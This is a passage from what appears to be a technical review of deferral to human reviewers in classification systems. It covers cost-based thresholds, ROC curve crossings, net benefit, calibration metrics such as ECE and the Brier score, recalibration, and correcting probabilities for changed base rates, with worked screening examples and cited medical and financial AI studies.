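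A simpler policy in the same comparison reviewed 75% of days and caught 93.2% of the classifier's errors, the highest share of any policy. It cost 1.244 per day, whereas a perfect reviewer who checked every day would have cost 1. The figures imply that the policy overlooked six errors and that all six were missed warm days, a detail that a count of errors caught does not show.

When Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a miss from 1 to 500, the share of days that their program sent to review rose from 1.7% to 44%. Deferral cost slightly more than leaving every answer to the classifier when a miss cost 5, but 78% less when a miss cost 100. Most of that reduction didn't require reviewers, since a fully automatic system with a decision criterion adjusted for the costs had a cost of 0.596 per day, close to the 0.567 of the program with reviews. Any proposal for deferral should therefore be compared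 with the same classifier using a cost-adjusted criterion.

These results come from one river, simulated reviewers and a test period in which 55% of days were positive. The six-signal program had lower costs than raw confidence on six of 12 other classifiers and higher costs on the other six.

The ranking of classifiers can also depend on how heavily errors are penalized. In *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025) count a right answer as +1, a deferral as 0 and a wrong answer as −k. If confidence is an accurate probability, the system should accept an answer when confidence exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1 and 91% for k = 10. Of the four models they compared on DVD reviews, the most accurate had the highest value at k = 1. At k = 10, its value was −1.17, much worse than deferring everything, which scores 0, while plain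 logistic regression had a value of 0.03. Recalibrating the confidence of both models raised these values to 0 and 0.06.

### Equal areas, different workloads

The area under a ROC curve may not show which classifier needs fewer reviews. Triage uses the ordinary, type-1 curve, which plots the share of positive cases that reviewers see against the share of negative cases they see as the deferral threshold varies. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. In the running example, it is 0.921.

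Now take a second classifier whose scores for positive cases have 1.5 times the spread of its scores for negative cases, so that some positives are obvious and others barely visible. Under the Gaussian model, with the spread for negative cases set to 1,

AUROC = Φ(distance between the means / √(1 + s²))

where s is the spread for positive cases. With s = 1.5, a distance of 2.55 gives the same AUROC of 0.921. The table shows how many of the 9,800 negative cases reviewers would have to read with each classifier.

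| Share of positive cases to reach | Equal spread | 1.5 times the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 220 | 50 |
| 80% | 1,210 | 970 |
| 90% | 2,320 | 2,600 |
| 99% | 6,150 | 8,100 |

The curves cross at about 86% of positive cases. Below that point, the classifier with the wider spread is better because its obvious cases stand out. Above it, that classifier is worse because its barely visible cases are mixed in with the negatives. To reach 99% of the positives, reviewers would have to read 63% of the negatives with equal spread and 83% with the wider spread. When misses are very harmful, this end of the curve is the one that matters, and the total area under the curve does not show the difference.

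Such crossings occur in practice. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed three scores that hospitals use to detect deteriorating patients, based on 362,926 stays in seven Connecticut hospitals. In 4.6% of cases the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. The curves for the three scores, NEWS, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index, all cross, although the original study had concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two. NEWS was best when staff could respond to alarms for more than 5% of cases. When they could respond to fewer, NEWS2 was best if most alarms had to be genuine, and the Rothman Index was best if more false alarms were acceptable.

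### Costs, error budgets and capacity

Many organisations can't state the cost of a miss in units of review time. Franc and colleagues mention this difficulty for cases where the two costs have different physical units, and analyse two alternatives. The first is to set an error budget and accept as many answers as it allows. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues did this for brain scans. The second is to fix the coverage, and therefore the number of reviews, and minimise errors among the accepted answers.

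Franc and colleagues prove that these two rules and Chow's have the same form. Each ranks cases by expected loss and accepts those below a cut, with a random choice among ties if necessary. The rules differ only in how they set the cut. If an organisation already has a good ranking, what remains is to choose the cut, and the different rules can lead to very different choices. These are the results in the running example:

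| Rule | Cases reviewed | Positive cases reviewed | Lowest risk reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of cleared cases are positive | 350 | 104 | 12% |
| Capacity for 1,000 reviews | 1,000 | 148 | 4.0% |
| At most 0.5% of cleared cases are positive | 1,240 | 156 | 3.1% |
| A miss costs 50 | 1,350 | 160 | 2.8% |
| A miss costs 500 | 5,080 | 195 | 0.28% |

When positives are rare, an error budget that sounds strict can require very little review. A budget of 2% would let the system clear all 10,000 cases without review, because only 2% are positive. Even a budget of 1% leaves 96 positive cases unreviewed. The budget also stays the same whether the miss cost is 50 or 500, unless whoever set it took the harm into account.

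A capacity limit works much like an assumed miss cost. With room for 1,000 reviews, the clinic stops reviewing at a risk of 4.0%, which would be the right threshold if a miss cost about 34. If a miss really costs 500, the next review would save about 17 times as much as it costs, even after subtracting the reviewer's time and expected errors. The disagreement between the rules is then a reason to hire more reviewers. If a miss costs 50 and the clinic has staff for 3,000 reviews, the cost rule would leave more than half of that capacity unused, while a fixed quota would fill it with cases not worth reviewing.

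Yu and colleagues prove that a limited number of reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving. The benefit of each further review then shrinks. In their river data, the best method for ranking cases changed with the share of days reviewed. One method was best at 5% to 10%, another at 15% to 20% and a third at 30% to 50%.

The cost of a review may also vary during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies cases that wait in a queue for a limited number of experts. Waiting also has a cost, so the best decision for a case depends on how many others are already in the queue. A fixed threshold would send experts too many cases at busy times and too few at quiet ones.

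Reviewers may also limit the share of negative cases they are willing to receive. Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be genuine. In the running example, that requirement would allow about 370 reviews, which would include 106 positive cases. At a miss cost of 50, only 12% of reviewed cases are positive, and at a miss cost of 500, only 4% are. A bedside alarm interrupts more work than a second look at an image, so screening staff might accept a lower share of positive cases. But if staff stop paying attention because most cases in the queue are negative, the calculation that justified the queue would no longer hold.

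### Systems with two thresholds

So far, every case above the deferral threshold has gone to a reviewer. In a system with two thresholds, the classifier also settles the most suspicious cases alone, by answering "yes". An automatic "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It is cheaper than a review when p is above

[Sp × F − r] / [Sp × F + (1 − Se) × M]

With a miss cost of 50, this upper threshold is 38%, and only about 80 cases exceed it. Raising the miss cost to 500 lowers the threshold to 6.8%, and about 620 cases exceed it. This happens because the reviewer wrongly dismisses one positive case in ten, and each of these misses now adds ten times as much to the total cost. Skipping review for those 620 cases would reduce the total cost from 18,370 to about 13,690.

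The saving is real only if the false-alarm cost of 5 covers everything that follows an automatic "yes". If the next step is a biopsy, the cost may be far higher, and many clinics would want a person to confirm the finding first. Reviewers may also miss obvious cases less often than faint ones, contrary to the formula's assumption.

As the cost of a review rises, the two thresholds move closer together. With a miss cost of 50, they meet when a review costs about 3.9. Above that cost, the clinic does better with no reviews and a single threshold at F/(F + M), or 9.1%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even cost for a different deferral method by comparing the method's total cost to that of a classifier with the best single threshold.

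*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* searches for the best pair of thresholds for a fixed number of reviews, assuming accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers. If the aim is to maximise accuracy, the expected gain from a review is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so reviewers should see the cases closest to 50%. In the running example, they would again see hundreds of "yes" answers before the first miss. If the aim is a high F1 score, an average of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall, the best region for review is no longer centred on 50% and depends on the base rate.

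The framework's simulations tested 900 threshold pairs on each of three score distributions. In the balanced distribution, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. For a real system that matches database records, the estimated F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs under review. That estimate relies on the system's own probabilities because the batch had no correct answers to check against. The framework does not yet handle unequal error costs, but according to the paper, future work could add them to the same search.

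### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use net benefit to connect a model's performance to a threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to read it. For n cases and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

Here a positive is any case above the threshold, which in triage means any case sent to review. The factor t/(1 − t) determines how many unnecessary reviews count as much as one necessary review. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending samples to an expert. At a threshold of 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and at 30% it counts as 2.3 times as bad.

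For the running example with a miss cost of 50, t is 2.8% and t/(1 − t) is 0.0284. That equals 1.25/44, where 1.25 is the expected cost of reviewing a negative case and 44 is the expected saving from reviewing a positive one. The net benefit is

0.0160 − 0.1195 × 0.0284 = 0.0126

This is equivalent to reaching 126 positive cases per 10,000 with no unnecessary reviews. Clearing everything costs 10,000 and triage costs 4,470. The difference is 5,530, or about 126 times 44. Net benefit and the cost rule are therefore the same calculation in different units.

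A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with two simple policies, here reviewing every case and reviewing none. With a miss cost of 50, reviewing every case has a net benefit of −0.0078, which is worse than reviewing none, whose net benefit is always 0. With a miss cost of 500, triage has a net benefit of 0.0182 and reviewing every case 0.0173. The classifier's efficiency is still perfect at this higher miss cost, but its advantage over having no classifier shrinks to 9 positive cases per 10,000, and it mainly saves reading time.

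*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* notes that recent reporting guidelines for prediction models, such as TRIPOD+AI, recommend or at least mention net benefit. Peirce first published the net benefit formula in 1884, according to *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*.

### When the costs are in dispute

Calculating net benefit requires a threshold, and experts may not agree on one. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Different standards recommend the drug when a woman's estimated risk exceeds 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues propose averaging a model's losses over the whole disputed range and ignoring thresholds that nobody would defend.

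Their measure of loss, which they call regret, weights each false alarm by c and each miss by 1 − c, where c is the threshold. If all thresholds between a and b are equally plausible, the average regret is

1/(b − a) × [mean of (y − clip(q))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²]

Here q is the model's probability and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The clip function replaces any value below a with a and any value above b with b. With a = 0 and b = 1, the formula becomes the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes.

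Flores and colleagues tested four models on data from breast cancer screening. One was a version of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, adapted to a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, it had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, and its AUROC was 0.591, below the best model's 0.606. But at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, its average regret was about 18% lower than the other three models'. A clinic that chose by AUROC or by the Brier score over all thresholds would have picked a worse model for thresholds in that range.

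Ratigan and colleagues designed partial VOROS for settings that also limit the number of alarms and the share of them that may be false. These limits make only part of the ROC graph feasible. For each plausible cost ratio, partial VOROS takes the classifier's lowest-cost feasible threshold and calculates the share of the feasible region that would have a higher cost. It then averages this share over the range of ratios, so a higher value is better.

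Researchers used partial VOROS to choose among more than 140 models that predict deaths in hospital. One scenario put a miss at 6 to 9 times the cost of a false alarm and allowed alarms for up to half of all patients. Another put it at 20 to 40 times and allowed alarms for up to a tenth. On data from one hospital database, selecting by partial VOROS gave models with normalised costs of 0.261 in the first scenario and 0.538 in the second. Selecting by recall within the limits gave 0.302 and 0.538, and an earlier measure that ignored the limits gave 0.261 and 0.640. Partial VOROS thus matched the better of the two alternatives in each scenario. On a second database, some of the chosen models broke the limits on new patients. One had a precision of 0.44, below the minimum of 0.5.

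### The case for threshold-free measures

Such measures require inputs that people may be unable to provide. Ratigan and colleagues concede that cost ranges and alarm limits are probably hard to get from people without technical training. A developer who sells the same classifier to many hospitals can't know how each one is staffed or how heavily it weighs a miss. If someone guesses these inputs to calculate a cost, the resulting ranking may reflect little except the guess.

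Threshold-free measures avoid this problem and can rule out some models early. If one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, that classifier is at least as good at every combination of costs, and the area under its curve can't be smaller. A larger area doesn't guarantee that a classifier is at least as good at every combination of costs, as the crossing curves show, but a large gap in area still helps reduce dozens of candidates to a few.

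Flores and colleagues also say that AUROC is the right measure when decisions share a fixed quota whose size is still unknown, for example when a hospital plans to review the riskiest cases but hasn't decided how many. Once the quota is known, they recommend measuring performance at that number.

When decisions don't share a quota, AUROC still implies a set of costs. Flores and colleagues show that, for accurate probabilities, AUROC corresponds to average regret over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores, a result they credit to Hand (2009). In the running example, 49% of cases have a risk below 0.28%, so about half of the thresholds in the average would suit a miss cost above 500. Another 37% would suit a miss cost between 50 and 500, and the remaining 14% would suit one below 50. Nobody at the clinic chose these proportions, which would be different for a classifier with differently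 distributed scores.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends that researchers report several together, including AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. A developer can publish the first three before anyone has decided how the model will be used, and a hospital can add the last once it has decided how many unnecessary reviews it would accept to find one more case.

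## Calibration: when confidence must be a probability

The cost rule sends a case to review when its probability of being positive exceeds a threshold, such as 0.28% when a miss costs as much as 500 reviews. Applying the rule therefore means treating the classifier's score as a probability, but neither AUROC2 nor meta-d′ measures whether that probability is correct.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

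Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

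The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, use a standard way to split it into three parts, where ā is overall accuracy:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_b / n) × (conf_b − acc_b)²

resolution = Σ (n_b / n) × (acc_b − ā)²

uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

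Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when answers in some groups are right much more often than answers in others. The split is exact if all answers within each group have the same confidence.

Cacioli gives an example of two models that shows why a low ECE isn't enough. Model A always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time and states 95% when right and 60% when wrong, so its average confidence of 88% is too high. The formulas give:

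| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which answers to review. With model B, reviewing the fifth of answers at 60% confidence would catch every error. ECE ranks model A higher even though model B is more useful for this purpose, while the Brier score ranks model B higher because it also depends on resolution. In the running example, a screening program that assigned a 2% risk to every case would likewise have an ECE of zero and be useless for triage.

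Better calibration can come with lower resolution. Tang and Chen trained two versions of a medical model, one that writes its answer as text and one that outputs a probability for each possible answer. When the models judged which findings were present on chest X-rays, ECE was 0.30 for the first version and 0.01 for the second. Reliability, for which lower is better, fell from 0.129 to 0.001, but resolution also fell, from 0.078 to 0.010.

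Tang and Chen consider the loss of resolution harmless because the second version made far fewer errors among its most confident answers. That comparison also depends on each version's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the second version ranks its answers by confidence well enough. They also had to reconstruct the first version's probabilities from the likelihood of each possible answer, which may differ from the confidence it would have had in its own text.

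### When only the order matters

Suppose a clinic reviews every "yes" and the riskiest tenth of the "no" answers. This rule uses only the order of the cases. Any strictly increasing recalibration changes the stated risks but sends the same cases to reviewers.

Platt scaling is a common recalibration of this kind. It takes a score s and fits two numbers, a and b, to cases with known outcomes:

recalibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

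The order stays the same as long as a is positive. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant, which also preserves the order. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can create ties but never reverses the order of two cases.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note that such methods could not have improved their results on brain scans, because relabelling the thresholds would not change which answers lie above each one. An increasing recalibration can correct confidence that is at the wrong level, but it won't help if confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli writes that a model needs recalibration if it discriminates well but monitors itself poorly, but this is true only in the first case.

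The cost rule depends on the confidence values themselves, not just their order. Suppose the classifier in the running example exaggerates by reporting log-odds 1.5 times the true ones. A case with a true risk of 1.9% then gets a stated risk of 0.28%. The order of the cases and AUROC2 among the "no" answers do not change, so a clinic with capacity for 1,000 reviews would still reach 148 positive cases. But a clinic that applied the 0.28% threshold would review 1,760 cases instead of 5,080 and clear 31 positive cases instead of 5, which would raise its total cost by 42%.

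The ECE of these exaggerated risks would be only about 0.01, or one percentage point. Most cases have a risk close to zero, so even a large relative error is small in absolute terms. Temperature scaling with a constant of 1.5 would correct the error completely, but the clinic would first have to notice it.

### Errors near the threshold

An error in stated risk changes a decision only if it moves a case across the threshold. Stating 40% for a case with a true risk of 60% does no harm, because the case goes to review either way. Suppose instead that 1,000 cases, a tenth of the total, have a stated risk of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.5%. The system clears all of them, including five positive cases, although their true rate is above the 0.28% threshold. Under the cost rule, clearing the group costs the clinic more than reviewing it would, by about the price of 1,000 reviews. But the group adds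 only 0.0004 to the ECE.

ECE might not show the error at all. Researchers often calculate it using ten groups of equal width, the first covering risks from 0 to 10%. In the running example, that group would hold about 96% of the cases, and errors in opposite directions within it could cancel out.

ECE does limit the harm from acting on miscalibrated probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites a proof that this holds for every decision with bounded payoffs, but notes that the limit is loose. With a miss cost of 500, the benefit of reviewing a case changes by about 450 for each unit of probability, so an ECE of 0.01 guarantees only that the clinic's loss per case is at most the cost of about 4.5 reviews. That guarantee is useless here, because reviewing every case would cost only about 2.2 per case in total. The actual loss from the exaggerated risks is about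 0.8.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, add that ECE is very hard to estimate when scores are continuous, because few cases share the same score. They propose Cutoff Calibration Error instead. For every possible range of stated probabilities, they take the difference between the number of positive cases and the number those probabilities imply, then divide it by the total number of cases. The largest result is the Cutoff Calibration Error. Researchers can estimate it from a reasonable amount of data, and the extra loss from using the scores as they are, compared with the best rule that preserves their order, is at most twice this error.

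Rossellini and colleagues also show that isotonic regression keeps this error under control as data accumulate, whereas Platt scaling can fail to, even with unlimited data. Platt scaling can only fit one family of S-shaped curves. If the true relationship has another shape, the curve may fit most cases well and still be wrong near the deferral threshold. Rossellini and colleagues' measure still has the problem of scale. The group with a true rate of 0.5% would contribute only 0.0004, so a clinic would have to judge the value against its own miss cost.

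### How many cleared cases to check

To test calibration near the threshold, a clinic must find out what happened to cases that the system would clear. If 0.28% of these cases were positive, the chance of finding no positives among n of them would be (1 − 0.0028)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at about 1,070 cases, so a clinic that checks that many and finds no positives can conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is at most 0.28%. If it finds one positive, it needs about 1,690 cases for the same conclusion.

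A good system could easily fail this test. In the running example, with correct probabilities and a miss cost of 500, about 0.09% of cleared cases are positive. A random sample of 1,070 cleared cases would contain one positive on average, and the chance of finding none is about 37%. If the clinic checked 4,000 cases, it could allow up to five misses, and the system would pass about 82% of the time.

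Even a successful test covers only the average of the cases sampled. The share of positives can be low across the cleared pile but too high among cases just below the threshold. If the clinic is worried about a group that makes up a tenth of cleared cases, a random sample needs about 10,700 cases to include 1,070 from that group. Sampling the group directly would take far fewer. The checks must also be accurate. If they overlook one positive case in ten, finding no positives in 1,070 cases shows only that the share is at most 0.31%.

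### Rescaling works better than prompting

For many current models, the errors in stated confidence are much larger than in the screening example. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight vision-language models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of questions about medical images. They measured confidence either by asking the model for a number or by generating 20 answers and checking how much the answers agreed. With the second method, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently better calibrated.

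Byun and colleagues then compared different prompts with recalibration after the fact, fitting the recalibration on some questions and testing it on others. For the medium-sized models, the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions was 0.419. The best prompt, which asks for several possible answers with a probability for each, lowered it to 0.356, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.042 and isotonic regression to 0.035. On questions with a fixed set of answers, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.243 to 0.038. The remaining error was about 0.10 when measured with groups of equal size instead of equal width, so the measured error depends considerably on the choice of groups.

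Platt scaling did not help identify the wrong answers. For InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on questions with fixed answers, AUROC2 was 0.522 both before and after scaling. The model's average confidence became more accurate, but a reviewer who started with the least confident answers would still have done little better than choosing at random.

Byun and colleagues added a second signal to improve the order as well. They slightly altered each image, generated new answers, and scored how likely the original answer was to be unsupported by the image. Combining this score with confidence raised AUROC2 by 5.3 percentage points on average, mostly on open-ended questions. Between 100 and 200 labelled examples gave nearly the full benefit. This is far fewer than the 1,070 checked cases above because these models are often wrong, so even a small sample contains many errors.

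Developers can also train a model to state better confidence. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Separating Capability from Confidence* that rewarding a model for its stated confidence while it learns to answer can push its ratings towards 0 and 1. A triage system would then have few intermediate values to use as a threshold. The researchers instead leave the trained model unchanged, estimate confidence from its internal states with separate small programs, and apply temperature scaling to the results.

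### Financial charts and error budgets

*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration directly with the amount of work a system could automate. Five models answered questions about financial charts and documents, and seven methods estimated confidence in the answers. With P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "true" is the confidence score. InternalInspector and BICR are small programs that estimate confidence from the model's internal states. The researchers had trained both only on questions about ordinary photographs.

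These are the results for English-language financial documents, with all five models combined. Yield is the highest coverage within the error budget.

| Method | ECE | AUROC2 | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 | Yield at 5% budget | Yield at 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.325 | 0.737 | 47.4% | 0% | 21.1% |
| InternalInspector | 0.124 | 0.589 | 3.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| BICR | 0.138 | 0.619 | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

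P(True) had by far the highest yield of the three methods, although it was the worst calibrated. Its poor calibration did not matter because the researchers chose each threshold using the correct answers, so only the order of the scores mattered. The study nevertheless concludes that deferral needs calibration and that only the two trained programs give scores that are safe to threshold. Calibration does matter when someone sets a threshold in advance, for example at 0.8, and expects at least 80% of the accepted answers to be right. With P(True), such a threshold would accept nearly half of the wrong answers.

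Yields also varied greatly between models. On charts, Qwen3-VL-8B with InternalInspector could keep 49.6% of its answers at a 5% budget and 94.4% at 20%. InternVL3.5-14B was almost as accurate, but it could keep 0% and 18.1% with InternalInspector, compared with 35.5% and 72.7% with P(True). On Chinese-language documents, no model could keep any answers at 5% with any of the three methods. As with the brain scans, all these yields are probably too high because the thresholds were chosen after the fact.

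### What local labels buy

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested how well a confidence threshold holds on new questions about medical images. They applied a fixed threshold of 0.8 to two methods, BICR and InternalInspector, which they had trained on ordinary photographs. The threshold accepted at least one answer in 28 combinations of method, model and question set. In 12 of those, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. Better average calibration therefore doesn't make a fixed threshold safe.

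A hospital can instead use its own labelled questions to certify a threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 100 possible thresholds and accepted one only if a statistical bound showed, with 95% confidence, that the error rate would stay within the budget. Across all budgets, models and samples of labels, certified thresholds led to error rates above 20% on new questions in 1 of 210 cases. Thresholds that merely met the budget on the labelled questions did so in 409 of 778.

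Neither ECE nor AUROC2 predicted how many answers a method could certify. On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, InternalInspector had the lowest ECE, 0.031, but certified only 7.6% of answers at a 20% budget. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each successive word certified 11.5%, although its values aren't probabilities. These figures come from applying one threshold to five models of very different accuracy. For each of the three most accurate models alone, the best method certified about half of the answers.

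Labels can also be used to retrain the method that estimates confidence. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, using all of them to set BICR's threshold certified 6.8% of answers across the five models, while using half to retrain BICR and half to set the threshold certified 37.6%. But retraining leaves fewer labels for setting the threshold, which can reduce the certified share if the original confidence is already good. With 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B's certified share was 48.7% without retraining and 5.1% with it.

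No method certified any answers at a 5% budget in any of the 462 combinations tested. The models were right on only 31% to 72% of questions, so a screening classifier that is right on 97% of cases could do much better. But a 5% budget would be far too loose for screening when only 2% of cases are positive.

### Opposite errors on "yes" and "no"

A classifier can be calibrated over all its answers but badly miscalibrated for one kind of answer. If the classifier in the running example stated 96.8% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, because 96.8% of its answers are right. But only 31% of its "yes" answers are right, compared with 99.0% of its "no" answers, so its confidence would be far too high for "yes" and slightly too low for "no". Even the smaller error would lead the clinic to review all 9,677 "no" answers, because their stated risk would be 3.2%, above the 2.8% threshold for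 a miss cost of 50.

Recalibration can create this pattern. MedGemma-4B's confidence averaged 95% on the glioma patients' scans that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used, but only 54% of its answers were right. If it had stated 95% every time, Platt scaling on all answers would have lowered its confidence to 54%. By the published rates, 84% of its "yes" answers and 38% of its "no" answers were right, so the recalibrated confidence would have been 30 points too low for "yes" and 16 points too high for "no". In triage, an overconfident "no" is the more dangerous error.

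*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, under which confidence must match accuracy separately for each answer the classifier gives. Developers can meet it by recalibrating confidence separately for "yes" and "no" answers, or by calibrating the estimated risk that a case is positive. The second method gives calibrated confidence in both answers if the classifier's answer depends only on that estimate.

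Splitting the results by the true answer is not a valid substitute. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could judge if two people discussing maps had understood each other. ECE was 0.094 when the correct answer was "yes" and 0.403 when it was "no". Even perfect calibration can produce such a gap, though this model may well be overconfident. In the running example with correct probabilities, the classifier's 100 misses have an average confidence of about 95%, and all of them are wrong. Nobody can separate these cases from the correct "no" answers without knowing the truth, so their high confidence isn't a calibration error.

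Pooling tasks can also hide calibration errors. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used a model that outputs probabilities to detect unwanted behaviour by AI systems. Its ECE was 0.047 when all benchmarks were pooled, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168, where a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.074 by chance alone. The model still ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average stated probability typically differed from the benchmark's share of positive cases by 12.5 percentage points.

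## Base rates and changes of population

A classifier's probabilities can be accurate in one hospital and far too high in another where the disease is rarer. The argument's fourth premise is that a deferral threshold keeps its meaning in the population the system will serve. This is hard to satisfy because the test data seldom have the same base rate as that population. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that developers often deliberately train medical classifiers on data with a more even balance of positive and negative cases than in practice.

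### One classifier in three populations

Suppose the classifier in the running example stays the same and only the prevalence changes, from 50% in the test set to 2% in the clinic and then 0.2% in a wider screening programme. The table gives the results for 10,000 cases in each population.

| | 50% positive | 2% positive | 0.2% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers that are right | 96% | 31% | 4% |
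| "No" answers that are misses | 34% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC2, "no" answers only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AUROC2, all answers | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reviews needed to reach 90% of positives | 5,680 | 2,500 | 2,380 |
| Reviews per positive case reached | 1.3 | 14 | 132 |

The same score cut, −0.28, sends 90% of positive cases to review in all three populations. Between 2% and 0.2%, the number of reviews hardly changes, because nearly all the cases above the cut are negative. But reviewers find 18 positive cases instead of 180, so the cost of finding one rises from 14 reviews to 132. (So many negative cases in a row may also affect how carefully people read them.)

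A change in base rates alone does not affect d′ or the M-ratio, because both depend on rates within each kind of case. Servajean and Servajean created their missing-word task by deleting a "the" with a probability of one half. An observer with GPT-5's d′ of 2.84 on this task and a criterion midway between the two means would be right in 92% of its reports of a missing word. If only one sentence in a hundred lacked the word, the same observer would be right in 11% of such reports.

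The pooled AUROC2 does rise as the condition gets rarer, but this is misleading because confidence is no better at identifying misses. AUROC2 depends on the base rate as well as on d′ and the decision criterion, because the base rate determines which errors are most common. Misses make up 96% of the classifier's errors in the half-positive test set, but at a base rate of 0.2%, 96% of the errors are false alarms, which tend to have low confidence. The AUROC2 of the two-level score that only repeats the answer rises even more, from 0.35 to 0.84 to 0.98, for the same reason that the correlation changed sign on brain scans.

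### Correcting for a new base rate

If the prevalence changes from π to π′, the clinic can correct the probabilities without retraining the classifier. The correction multiplies the odds that a case is positive:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

When prevalence falls from 2% in the clinic to 0.2% in the wider programme, the odds for each case are multiplied by 49/499, or about a tenth, so a case with a risk of 2.8% in the clinic has a risk of 0.28% in the programme. The correction can be much larger when the classifier comes from a balanced test set, in which half the cases are positive. A case with a score of 0 has a risk of 50% in that set, 2% in the clinic and 0.2% in the programme.

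Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the general correction for changed base rates from Bayes' rule. They multiply the classifier's probability for each category by the ratio of that category's new share to its old share, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Their example is a case-control study, in which researchers recruit as many people with a disease as without it.

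The derivation assumes that positive cases produce the same distribution of scores in the new population as in the old one, and that negative cases do too. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the observed features and only its frequency differs between populations. The assumption is less suitable for outcomes such as the time until an event, because the patient's features help determine the outcome.

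The clinic also needs to know the new prevalence. Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled cases. Their method starts from the old prevalence, corrects every probability, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, repeating these steps until the estimate stops changing. In one test, they trained a neural network on artificial data split evenly between two categories and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases, of which 10% belonged to the first category. The method estimated that share at 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for an older method based on the classifier's known error rates. Correcting the probabilities with the new method's estimates still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share.

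Estimating a very low prevalence in this way is much harder. For the running classifier at 0.2%, the older method would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled cases. Even a method that made full use of the scores would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, as large as the prevalence. A screening programme would probably need disease registers or a labelled sample instead.

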